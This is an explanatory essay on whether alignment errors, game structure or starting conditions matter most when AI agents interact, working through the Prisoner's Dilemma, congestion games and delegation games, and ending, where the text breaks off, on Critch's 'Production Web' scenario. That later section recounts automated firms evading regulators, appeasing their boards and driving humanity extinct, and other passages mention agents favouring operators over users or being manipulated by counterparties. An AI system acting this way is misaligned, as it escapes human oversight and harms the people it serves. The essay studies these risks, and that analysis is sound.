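# Do small alignment errors matter more than game structure and starting conditions when AI systems interact?

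## What is being compared

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts with little supervision for a person or organization, called its principal. It books, buys, negotiates or calls on other software. Agents increasingly deal with agents that work for other principals, and each principal's outcome then depends on the combined actions of all the agents. The Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well.

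Three factors shape the outcome when AI systems interact. Alignment fidelity is how closely an agent's objectives and behaviour match what it should pursue, and a gap between them is an alignment deviation. Game structure covers who the players are, what they can do and know, what they gain or lose from each outcome, and the rules, communication channels and sanctions that apply to them. Initial conditions are the state at the start of the interaction, including the mix of strategies in play, the resources, the history and the beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether small deviations can outweigh the other two factors. Part of the disagreement is factual, but a good part of it arises because writers use "alignment" and "matters" to mean different things.

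### Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service that many AI assistants share, each working for a different user. An assistant can limit its use of the service or consume as much as it can get, and if too many consume all they can, the service slows down for everybody. In a similar real case, crawlers competing to collect training data overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline.

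In a simplified version of the example, two assistants, one acting for Ana and one for Ben, each choose once and cannot talk to each other. Holding back counts as cooperating and grabbing as defecting. Each cell below gives Ana's payoff, then Ben's, then the average of the two.

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 (average 3) | 0, 5 (average 2.5) |
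| **Ana's agent defects** | 5, 0 (average 2.5) | 1, 1 (average 1) |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the game's discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on colleagues in 1950. Any payoffs create the dilemma if a lone defector does best, followed by a player in mutual cooperation, then a player in mutual defection, then a lone cooperator (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0).

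A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every situation the game can produce. With one round and no information, that plan is a single move. A payoff is the value of an outcome to a principal. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ana gets 5 when her agent defects and 3 when it cooperates. If Ben's agent defects, she gets 1 when her agent defects and nothing when it cooperates. Defection is better for Ana either way, and by symmetry the same holds for Ben.

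An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can gain 2 by defecting. Neither are the two outcomes where only one agent cooperates, because that agent can gain 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it has the lowest welfare of the four outcomes. Welfare here means the average payoff of the principals, which is 1 under mutual defection and 3 under mutual cooperation.

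Each of the three factors can be changed in this example. A change in fidelity alters the agent but not the payoff table. Ana's agent might misread the payoffs, or occasionally make the move that is worse for her. A change in structure alters the table. If the service charges 3 points to any agent that defects, a lone defector nets 2, less than the 3 it would have had by cooperating, and mutual defection nets minus 2 each. Cooperation is now the better move whatever the other agent does, so the same two agents cooperate even though they are no more faithful than before.

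Initial conditions don't affect a single round of this game, because defection gives an agent the higher payoff whatever the other does. They matter once the agents meet repeatedly. Under tit for tat, for example, each agent copies what the other did in the previous round. With the same agents and the same payoffs, the average payoff then depends on the round they start from. If both agents cooperated in that round, they keep cooperating and average 3. If only one defected, they take turns defecting and average 2.5. If both defected, they keep defecting and average 1.

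### Faithful to whom?

Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about their own payoff, and each has an agent that serves them perfectly. Both agents defect, and Ana and Ben each get 1. Training either agent to be more loyal could not raise that payoff.

Suppose both agents instead aim to maximize the average of the two payoffs. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields an average of 3 and defecting yields 2.5. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 2.5 and defecting yields 1. An agent with this objective therefore cooperates whatever the other agent does, and when both agents have it, each principal receives 3.

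People describe both kinds of agent as aligned. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate the two meanings. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In their first example, Ted builds a tool for screening job applications and removes applicants' race from the training data to avoid bias. The tool's decisions are still biased because names and addresses carry the same information. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the tool doesn't do what Ted intended. In their second example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. Mark's system is directly aligned because it does what he built it to do, but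 it is not socially aligned.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same move can be aligned by one standard and a deviation by the other. Suppose Ana's agent maximises average welfare and cooperates, while Ben's agent serves only Ben and defects. Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 5, so average welfare is 2.5, compared with 1 if both had defected. Ana's agent has done the best it could for everyone affected, but it has failed Ana, who would have got 1 if it had defected.

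The dilemma requires the principals to want different things, but they need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when players each rationally pursue their own goals, whatever those goals are, they may all be less successful than if they had not. For example, two relief charities, each devoted to its own patients and competing for the same trucks, could face the situation in the table above.

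Recent work on language models measures an agent's loyalty to its principal as a separate property. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, argue that the usual training targets of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty do not specify how an agent should protect its principal's strategic interests. They test whether the agent leaks information that the other side can exploit and whether it accepts claims that the other side plants to manipulate it. Neither general capability nor existing alignment training guaranteed good results on their test of 10,298 samples. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study an agent that talks to its principal in one channel and to a counterparty in another. The agent had to resist the counterparty without becoming so guarded that it refused the principal's own legitimate requests. Both studies concern direct alignment only, so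 Ana's agent would still defect even with a perfect score on either test.

Even "its own principal" can be ambiguous. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users as principals. A shopping assistant that favours the operator's products over what the user would prefer may be faithful to the operator but not to the user.

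Much of the dispute about alignment and structure comes from using "alignment" in both senses. Suppose two observers watch Ana's and Ben's agents defect and agree on every fact. The one thinking of social alignment concludes that the agents are misaligned and that better objectives would fix the problem, while the one thinking of direct alignment concludes that the agents are perfectly aligned and the game is at fault. Korinek and Balwit's remedies depend on the same distinction. Direct alignment calls mostly for more robust implementation. Social alignment problems usually arise from conflicts between individual and group goals, so they call for governance, which in the terms used here means changing the structure of the game.

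Researchers on multi-agent systems also use "alignment" to mean agreement among the agents' own objectives, as Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*. In their example, agents for a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, so they are aligned with one another on the main task, but the governments want their own citizens served first and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could settle those differences and still distribute the aid unjustly. A claim that "small alignment errors" matter most therefore means little until we specify which party the agent should be serving.

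### What "matters more" can mean

The second vague term is "matters more". It has at least three readings, which can give different answers even in the two-agent game. Here, the fine on defection represents structure. The measure of fidelity is the share of rounds in which an agent makes the worse move for its own principal. On this scale from 0 to 1, one round in a hundred is a small error. The averages below exclude fines because they only move money from one party to another.

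**The effect of a small change.** One way to compare the factors is to change each slightly, hold the others fixed, and see how far the outcome moves. With no fine and two faithful agents, the average is 1. Introducing a fine of 0.01 changes nothing, because defecting is still the better choice for each agent. If each agent instead errs once in a hundred rounds, the average rises by about 0.03, because each slip into cooperation loses the agent's own principal 1 but gains the other principal 4. Fidelity therefore matters more in this case, but the ranking depends on the starting point. With a fine just below 2, the agents can settle into a pattern in which one defects and the other cooperates, for an average of 2.5. With a fine just above 2, both cooperate and the average is 3. Raising the fine by 0.01 across that threshold can therefore raise the average by 0.5, far more than a one per cent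 error rate would change it.

**The share of variation.** This comparison measures how much of the spread in outcomes across real cases comes from each factor. Suppose half of all services charge no fine and half charge 3, while error rates run from 0 to 2 per cent. The fine then accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in welfare. If no service charges a fine, error rates account for all of the variation and structure for none, although the game works exactly as before. The result therefore depends on which range of fines and error rates is considered realistic, and there is not yet much agreement on that for AI agents. The shares are also hard to separate when the factors are correlated. The statistician Ulrike Grömping, writing on regression in 2007, noted that dividing variance among factors has a simple and unique answer when they are uncorrelated, but is a hard problem when they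 are correlated, as they typically are outside experiments. For example, firms that train their agents carefully may well also be the ones that deploy them on well-policed platforms.

One way to compare the factors is by how bad outcomes can get when one factor is as bad as possible and the others are as good as possible. In the two-agent game this comparison is a tie, since perfectly faithful agents with no fine average 1, and so do agents that err in every round under a fine of 3. Larger claims about danger are usually about this worst case, and a tie is possible in general too. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), whose model has each principal hand its choices to one agent, proves that a game's only equilibrium can forfeit nearly all the available welfare even when every agent serves its principal perfectly. It also proves that for any degree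 of imperfection in how well agents play, some game exists in which that imperfection can reduce welfare from the ideal almost to the minimum. The proofs don't establish how common such games are, and the paper notes that small mistakes do far less damage in many games.

A claim such as "structure matters more than alignment" can therefore be true on one reading and false on another, even with the same evidence.

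All three readings are also harder to apply when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, which statisticians call an interaction effect. Suppose both users tell their agents to earn as much as possible, but both agents instead try to earn more than the other side. With no fine, agents with either objective defect, and the average is 1. With a fine of 3, agents with the intended objective cooperate and average 3. Agents with the mistaken objective still defect, because a lone defector finishes 2 points ahead of its rival and a lone cooperator finishes 2 points behind, so their average stays at 1. The same error has no effect in the first game and lowers the average by 2 points in the second, so the mean of the two effects would not describe either game.

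### The positions

One view is that the outcome depends mainly on the game's structure and partly on its starting conditions, so any competent agents in a game with bad incentives will end up in its bad equilibrium. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, holds that game-theoretic problems can keep a whole system from being aligned even when its agents share aligned values. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that greedy behaviour emerged unintentionally because each agent learned to pursue its own objective. The AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano also disagreed about how far faithful agents would protect their principals from such dynamics. The opposing view is that agents' small errors matter more, because each stage of an interaction amplifies or adds to them until they outweigh the effects of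 the rules and the starting conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* does not go that far, but it also focuses on agents, and proposes to identify which of their properties cause which outcomes when they interact. A third view is that the factors interact, so the damage from an error depends on the game and its starting conditions, and the merits of a game depend on who plays it. *Artificial Id* (2026) calls multi-agent alignment "an environmental problem as well as an individual one", and Carichon and colleagues argue that it depends on whether agents meet in a collaborative, mixed or competitive setting.

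## How a small change in objectives changes the result of a game

An agent's objective can be slightly wrong. Ana's agent might work for Ana but also care a little about Ben, perhaps because its training rewarded consideration for everyone in a conversation. We can represent this by having each agent maximise its own principal's payoff plus the other principal's payoff multiplied by a weight, *a*. An agent with a weight of 0 serves only its principal, and an agent with a weight of 1 values both principals equally. An agent with a negative weight counts the other principal's losses as gains. If a principal wants the agent to serve her alone, the alignment deviation is the distance of *a* from 0.

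### Bands and thresholds

The weight changes what the agents aim for, but not what Ana and Ben receive from each outcome. In this example, the Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3a to an agent with weight a and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if its weight is above 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1 + a, so the agent cooperates only if its weight is above 1/4. When both agents have the same weight, these thresholds divide the scale into three bands.

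| Weight on the other's payoff | Equilibrium | Total payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, one defects | 5 | 2.5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 6 | 3 |

Raising both weights from 0 to 0.24 changes nothing. Raising them from 0.24 to 0.26 lifts the average from 1 to 2.5, and further increases have no effect until the weights pass 2/3. Someone could therefore conclude that objectives are irrelevant to the outcome after testing only weights of 0 and 0.2, or that little else matters after testing only 0.2 and 0.3. If the agents should serve everyone affected, the intended weight is 1, but an agent with a weight of 0.7 behaves exactly like one with a weight of 1.

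If only Ana's agent deviates, a weight of 0.26 is enough to produce the result described earlier, in which her agent cooperates and Ben's defects. Average welfare rises, but Ana is worse off.

The jumps in the table also depend on the two agents settling on which of them gives way. The middle band has a third equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates at random with probability (4a − 1)/(1 + a). At a weight of 0.26, that probability is about 3 per cent and the average payoff is about 1.09. Both rise continuously from there, with the average payoff reaching 3 at a weight of 2/3. The same small deviation can therefore change the average payoff abruptly or gradually, depending on whether the agents can coordinate on separate roles.

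The thresholds depend on the game structure. If the service charges a fine F for each defection, they move from 1/4 and 2/3 to (1 − F)/4 and (2 − F)/3. With a fine of 0.9, the lower threshold is 0.025, so a weight of 0.03, which has no effect without the fine, moves the agents from mutual defection to the middle band. Changing the payoffs can also reverse the order of the thresholds. If a lone defector gets 3.1 instead of 5, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the weights pass about 0.03, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium until they reach about 0.48. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, in which the result depends on where the agents start.

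### More concern for others does not always help

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that care more about each other cooperate more, but in congestion games, caring more does not as reliably improve the result. Agents in a congestion game choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, and each resource becomes slower as more agents use it. Game theorists measure the resulting waste with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means no waste, and a value of 2 means that the worst equilibrium has twice the lowest possible total cost. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the value for the worst game in the class.

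Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study agents that minimise their own cost plus *a* times everyone else's, where *a* is the same weight as above but applied to costs instead of payoffs. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010) proved in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* that the price of anarchy is (5 + 4a)/(2 + a) when delays rise linearly with the number of users and all agents have the same weight. Concern for others therefore makes the worst case worse, raising the price of anarchy from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for agents that value everyone equally.

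A small game that Chen and colleagues use to show that the bound is exact also helps explain why. It has three agents, each with its own main link and side link. An agent can take a short route over its own two links, or a long route over the other two agents' main links and one of their side links. With the numbers scaled to whole minutes, a main link takes 4 minutes for each agent using it, and a side link takes 3.

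If all three agents take their short routes, each journey takes 7 minutes. If all three take their long routes, each main link carries two agents and each journey takes 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 minutes. If one agent then switched to its short route, its own journey would fall to 18 minutes, but another agent's would rise to 22. A selfish agent switches to save the minute. The other two then gain by switching as well, and all three journeys end up taking 7 minutes. An agent with a weight above 1/3 doesn't switch, because it gives more weight to the 3 minutes it would add to the other agent's journey than to the 1 minute it would save. If all three agents reason this way, their journeys continue to take 19 minutes each.

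Considerate agents don't always reach the better state. The 7-minute state is also an equilibrium for them, so they stay in it if they start there. Their concern for others makes this bad state stable, because no agent will take a first step that hurts somebody, even though later steps would more than make up for the harm. The best equilibrium, however, tends to improve with altruism. Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games, the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + a) times the minimum. This bound falls from 2 for selfish agents (a = 0) to 1 for fully altruistic ones (a = 1).

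The direction of the effect on the worst equilibrium depends on the class of game:

| Class of game | Price of anarchy | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | (5 + 4a)/(2 + a) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| The same, but each agent picks one resource from a common list | 4/(3 + a) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Sharing the fixed cost of facilities among n agents | n/(1 − a) | n | 2n | no limit |
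| Utility games, in which contributions to a joint result overlap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cost sharing gives the steepest increase. Suppose ten agents share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2, and a facility costing 1 stands empty. A selfish agent would move and pay 1. An agent with a weight of 0.5 also considers the group's total bill, which its move would raise from 20 to 21 because the other nine would still have to pay for the old facility. Its own saving of 1 exactly offsets that increase of 1, so it has no reason to move, and the group can go on paying twenty times what it needs to. The improvement in the second row of the table applies only when agents make definite choices. If they choose at random, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any weight.

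These figures change smoothly with the weight, unlike the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.01 moves the price of anarchy of linear congestion games from 2.5 to about 2.507. The change is smooth because each figure describes the worst game in the class at that weight. In the three-agent game, whether agents can leave the bad state still depends on which side of 1/3 the weight falls.

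Concern for others can help in road traffic. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, assume that drivers consider their own travel time plus a coefficient times the delay they cause to others. If every driver's coefficient is at least β, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network. A small error in β therefore changes this bound much more when β is close to zero. Lowering β from 1 to 0.99 raises the bound from 1 to about 1.01, while lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the bound from 50 to 100.

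That guarantee requires every driver to have some concern for others. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) considers traffic that mixes completely altruistic vehicles, such as benevolent self-driving cars, with completely selfish ones, such as human commuters. He compares congestion in the resulting equilibrium with congestion when everyone is selfish. In the networks he studies, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it falls to zero as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. A few selfish vehicles in an altruistic fleet can therefore do only limited harm. Partial altruism can also reduce congestion compared with complete selfishness, as *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) points out.

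Uneven concern weakens the guarantee for linear congestion games too. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the highest and lowest weights among the agents. If some agents are fully altruistic and others are selfish, the bound is 7, compared with 2.5 when all are selfish and 3 when all are altruistic. The 7 is only an upper limit, and actual games may never come near it.

### Delegation games

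In all these examples the agents' objectives change while the principals' interests stay the same. Sourbut and colleagues model this separation with what they call a delegation game, which consists of two games with the same moves. The agents play according to their scores in the first game, and the principals' payoffs in the second determine how good the outcome is.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and the beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both cars take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway gives each car the higher score whatever the other does, so both take it. The first passenger would have preferred the scenic route. She gets 2 on the shared motorway and would get 4 alone on the beach road. The second passenger gets 3 and would get 6 with the motorway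 to himself. The passengers therefore average 2.5, but they would average 5 if the first car took the beach road and the second took the motorway.

If the first car had its passenger's true preferences, it would take the beach road and both passengers would get their best result. Correcting only the second car's objective, which is also slightly off, would do much less, because its passenger gets 3 on either road while the first car is on the motorway. The average would rise from 2.5 to 3 if the second car changed roads and stay at 2.5 if it didn't.

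Sourbut and colleagues describe such games with four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. The calculation first puts both sets of scores on a common scale, because multiplying all of an agent's scores by ten, or adding five to each, leaves its preferences unchanged. This is done by subtracting a constant, such as the mean, and dividing by the overall size of the scores. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled sets. It equals 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are exactly opposed. In the version worked out for the cars, the first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.

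The same measure can be applied to Ana's and Ben's agents. With the scaling from the paper's experiments, an agent with a weight of 0.24 has an individual alignment of 0.90, and one with a weight of 0.26 has 0.89. The measure barely changes between these weights, although crossing the threshold between them raises the average payoff from 1 to 2.5. An agent with a weight of 1 has an individual alignment of only 0.45, even though both principals do best when both agents have this weight.

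Individual capability measures how well an agent plays for its own objective. An agent with an individual capability of 0.99 gets at least 99 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest score it could get, given what the other agents do. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that chooses its worse move once in a hundred times has an individual capability of exactly 0.99.

Collective alignment measures how closely the agents' preferences match. It is based on the distance between each agent's preferences and those of an imaginary agent that cares about the group's total score, with more weight given to agents that have more at stake. In Ana's and Ben's game, two agents that each serve only their own principal have a collective alignment of about 0.08, even though each is perfectly aligned individually.

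Collective capability measures how much of the potential gain from cooperation the agents achieve. It ranges from 0, where they are guaranteed no more than the worst equilibrium their play allows, to 1, where they do as well as their individual capabilities permit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst equilibrium gives an average payoff of 1 and the best outcome gives 3, so capable agents that are guaranteed an average of 2 have a collective capability of 0.5. They might achieve this through communication, commitments, norms or institutions, and the measure does not distinguish among these.

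The individual measures correspond roughly to direct alignment fidelity, as the term is used here, and the collective ones mostly to game structure. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any three measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value, so none is redundant. In practice, one change can still affect several measures. Collective alignment compares the agents' objectives, not the principals', so giving Ana's agent some concern for Ben both lowers its individual alignment and changes collective alignment.

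### A limit on the principals' loss

The paper's main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(W − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misaligned objectives. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and mᵢ is the size of its principal's payoffs, so an error matters more when the principal has more at stake. There are n principals, and K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured and equals 1 for Euclidean distance. The term is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal.

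The expression in square brackets describes how the agents play, measured in their own scores. W is the highest average score they could reach, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and wₑ is the average in the worst state that agents of their capability might settle into. The difference w₀ − wₑ is therefore the loss from imperfect play. The product (1 − CC)(W − w₀) is the part of the gain from cooperation that agents with collective capability CC may fail to achieve. The factor r converts the agents' scores into the principals' payoffs.

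The remainder R accounts for unequal treatment of the principals. For example, agents might strike a compromise that raises the total of their own scores but harms one principal more than it helps another. The remainder can be set to zero if the conversion factor is the same for every principal-agent pair, or if all the agents want exactly the same thing. Otherwise, perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative agents are certain only to reach an outcome where no principal could gain without another losing, which may not be the outcome with the highest average.

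Ana's and Ben's faithful agents in the original Prisoner's Dilemma have the right objectives and play without mistakes, so most of the terms drop out. The agents have no means of cooperating, so CC is 0 and the ceiling is 3 − 1 = 2, which equals the principals' actual loss.

Collective alignment appears in the theorem only through the remainder. Its main role is in a separate result about how well the principals could hope to do. Ideally, every player would get its favourite outcome at once. The paper shows that the gap between this ideal and the best attainable average is at most proportional to 1 minus collective alignment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ideal average is 5 and the best attainable average is 3, because Ana and Ben cannot both be the lone defector.

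### Why a linear bound does not make small errors harmless

The first term of the theorem is linear in misalignment, so halving every agent's misalignment halves the term. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, a 1 per cent error in objectives could do only about 1 per cent of the damage. But a changed objective can lead the agents to a different equilibrium, which changes w₀ too, so the damage can be larger.

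A small change in objectives can greatly change the result in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each defection lowers the payoff to the defector's principal by an extra 2.05, which nobody else receives. A lone defector gets 2.95, and mutual defection gives each side −1.05. Faithful agents both cooperate, so the average is 3 and there is no loss. If both agents are instead slightly rivalrous, with a weight of −0.02 on the other's payoff, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 − 0.06 = 2.94 and defecting is worth 2.95, so an agent defects. Against a defector, cooperating is still far better. One agent therefore defects while the other cooperates, and the average falls to 1.475.

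Each agent's individual alignment in this example is 0.99. The theorem's misalignment term rises from 0 to only 0.14, while its cooperation term rises from 0 to about 1.50 because the agents' worst equilibrium is now much worse than their best outcome. The actual loss is 1.525, so the theorem holds, but nearly all of the loss appears in the cooperation term, which does not include individual alignment. This does not prove that structure caused the loss, since the fine and the payoffs were the same before and after the change.

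A slight error in one agent is enough to end mutual cooperation. If only Ana's agent has the trace of rivalry, it defects while Ben's continues to cooperate. Ana loses 0.05 and Ben loses 3. Ana might never notice the error, and if she did, she would have little reason to pay to fix it.

### Perfect fidelity and almost total loss

Conversely, principals can lose nearly everything even when their agents are perfectly faithful and capable. Sourbut and colleagues show this using a Prisoner's Dilemma with extreme payoffs. For example, a lone defector might get 1, mutual cooperators 0.99 each, mutual defectors 0.01 each, and a lone cooperator 0. Both agents defect, so each principal receives 0.01 instead of the 0.99 available from mutual cooperation. The loss is 98 per cent of the full range of payoffs, and it gets arbitrarily close to 100 per cent as the payoff for mutual cooperation approaches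 1 and the payoff for mutual defection approaches 0.

The structure of this game makes perfect loyalty useless, but a small departure from loyalty changes the result almost completely. With these payoffs, both thresholds for the weight on the other's payoff fall to about 0.0101. If both agents have a weight of 0.02, cooperation is better for each of them whatever the other does, and the average payoff rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

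This kind of loss can also occur when interests are nearly identical. The paper's second construction is a Traveller's Dilemma. In one version, two agents each claim a whole number of dollars from 1 to 99. If the claims match, both principals get that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant's principal gets the lower claim plus $2, and the other principal gets the lower claim minus $1.

The two principals' payoffs never differ by more than 3 dollars on a scale of 0 to 100, so both want high claims. Yet if both agents claim 99, either can gain a dollar by claiming 98. The same incentive to undercut exists at every claim above 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 1. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

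Small changes in the agents' objectives do not prevent the principals' loss in this game. Undercutting by a dollar raises the payoff of an agent's own principal by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so an agent stops undercutting only if it gives the other's payoff a weight above 1/2. With faithful agents, the principals lose 98 per cent in both games, but preventing that loss takes a change in objectives about fifty times larger in this game than in the other. The size of the loss with faithful agents therefore does not indicate how much a small deviation in alignment would matter.

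### Small mistakes in play

An agent can also have the right objective but pursue it imperfectly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, even tiny mistakes of this kind can ruin the outcome for everyone.

In one such game, two agents each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, each principal gets 1. If only one chooses A, its principal gets 0.02. If both choose B, each principal gets 0.0198. Every other choice earns an agent's principal nothing. A is the best choice whatever the other agent does, so perfect agents both choose A and each principal gets 1. But suppose both agents are playing B, and each accepts any choice that earns at least 99 per cent of the best it could get given the other's choice. Switching to A alone would raise an agent's payoff only from 0.0198 to 0.02, so neither switches, and the principals get about 2 per cent of what they could have had.

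An agent's mistake looks small because the measure holds the other agent's mistake fixed. The damage also depends on the kind of mistake. If both agents aim for A but slip to B once in a hundred times, their individual capability is still about 0.99, but the average payoff is about 0.98. The same capability score can therefore occur with nearly the best outcome or nearly the worst.

This kind of collapse cannot happen in many games. Sourbut and colleagues consider games in which every state that slightly imperfect agents could settle into lies within a distance Δ of a true equilibrium. In such games, imperfect play reduces welfare by at most 2Δ times the average range of the players' payoffs. If Δ is 0.01 and payoffs range over 5 points, the loss is at most 0.1. The A, B and C game does not meet this condition, because mutual B is far from mutual A.

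Linear congestion games have a similar protection. The analysis by Chen and colleagues implies that for selfish agents in any state, total cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum plus 1.5 times the agents' combined regret, where regret is the extra cost an agent bears by not switching to the route it would take in the best overall arrangement. A small amount of regret therefore raises this limit only proportionately. The result also holds for agents that are still learning, provided that over time each does about as well on average as it would have by sticking to its best single choice.

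### What happens in random games

The lemmas describe games built to be as bad as possible. To test less contrived games, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten possible outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures from 0 to 1 while holding the other three at 0.9, and drew 25 games at each step. For each game, they averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes that agents with those measures could reach.

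Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which the paper attributes to coordination being easier when there are only a few outcomes. Collective alignment also limited how well the principals could do when other conditions were good. The paper repeated the experiment with roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, drawing ten games per step. The general pattern held, but the theoretical bounds became looser in the larger games and when the fixed measures were low. The theorem may therefore permit a much larger loss in a large game than typically occurs.

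The simulations are better evidence about averages than about the effect of small errors in a particular game. An average over 25 games can rise smoothly even if each game has a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds fall in different places. The random payoffs may also be quite unlike those of real services, where rules and prices often give many agents the same incentive at once. The thresholds could then coincide, and a small error shared by many agents could push them all past their thresholds together. The simulations also left out randomised choices, because no method could find all the near-equilibria involving them at that scale.

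The measures are also hard to apply to real systems, because nobody has a complete table of those systems' payoffs. In another set of simulations, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate all four measures from limited observations of 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. Researchers can directly compare how an agent and its principal value the observed outcomes, but to judge capability they must know how well the agent could have done with moves it may never have made.

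## When the structure of the game decides the outcome

In a delegation game with bad enough payoffs, perfectly faithful agents can lose nearly everything for their principals. Some writers make the stronger claim that certain processes end the same way whoever carries them out. If that holds for interacting AI systems, neither small alignment errors nor large improvements in alignment matter much.

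### Robust agent-agnostic processes

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates such processes with a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because somebody has to lead, but it makes little difference who. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may even find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's.

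Critch's main story about AI, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies build it into management software, and managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry. The most automated companies negotiate faster and begin to trade with one another. They form a web with robotic manufacturers that needs nothing from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies.

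Goods become plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they do. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

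Critch then retells the story with different actors, and it always ends the same way. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Critch attributes the shared ending to a control loop, meaning something that corrects departures from the process. In this case it is competitive pressure, which rewards faster production and eliminates slower producers, whoever they are.

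The stories illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it. Critch wrote every version and gave each the same ending, which shows only that he finds that outcome plausible in each case. The agents' preferences also matter to him. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against the marginalisation of humans as well as reducing competitive pressure, and calls the two approaches complementary and arguably both necessary.

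His shorter story about a "flash war" shows why. Two countries each threaten all-out retaliation if their detection systems report an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone, whether the retaliation is automatic or left to officers with orders to retaliate. This war requires both the threats and a malfunction, so either a more reliable detector or a less hostile relationship between the countries would make it less likely.

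### Where does an aligned firm fail its shareholders?

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano asked which decision in the Production Web an aligned firm would make against its shareholders' interests. Such a firm would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it produces and saves a great deal, but not why it would stop using the proceeds for its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the board.

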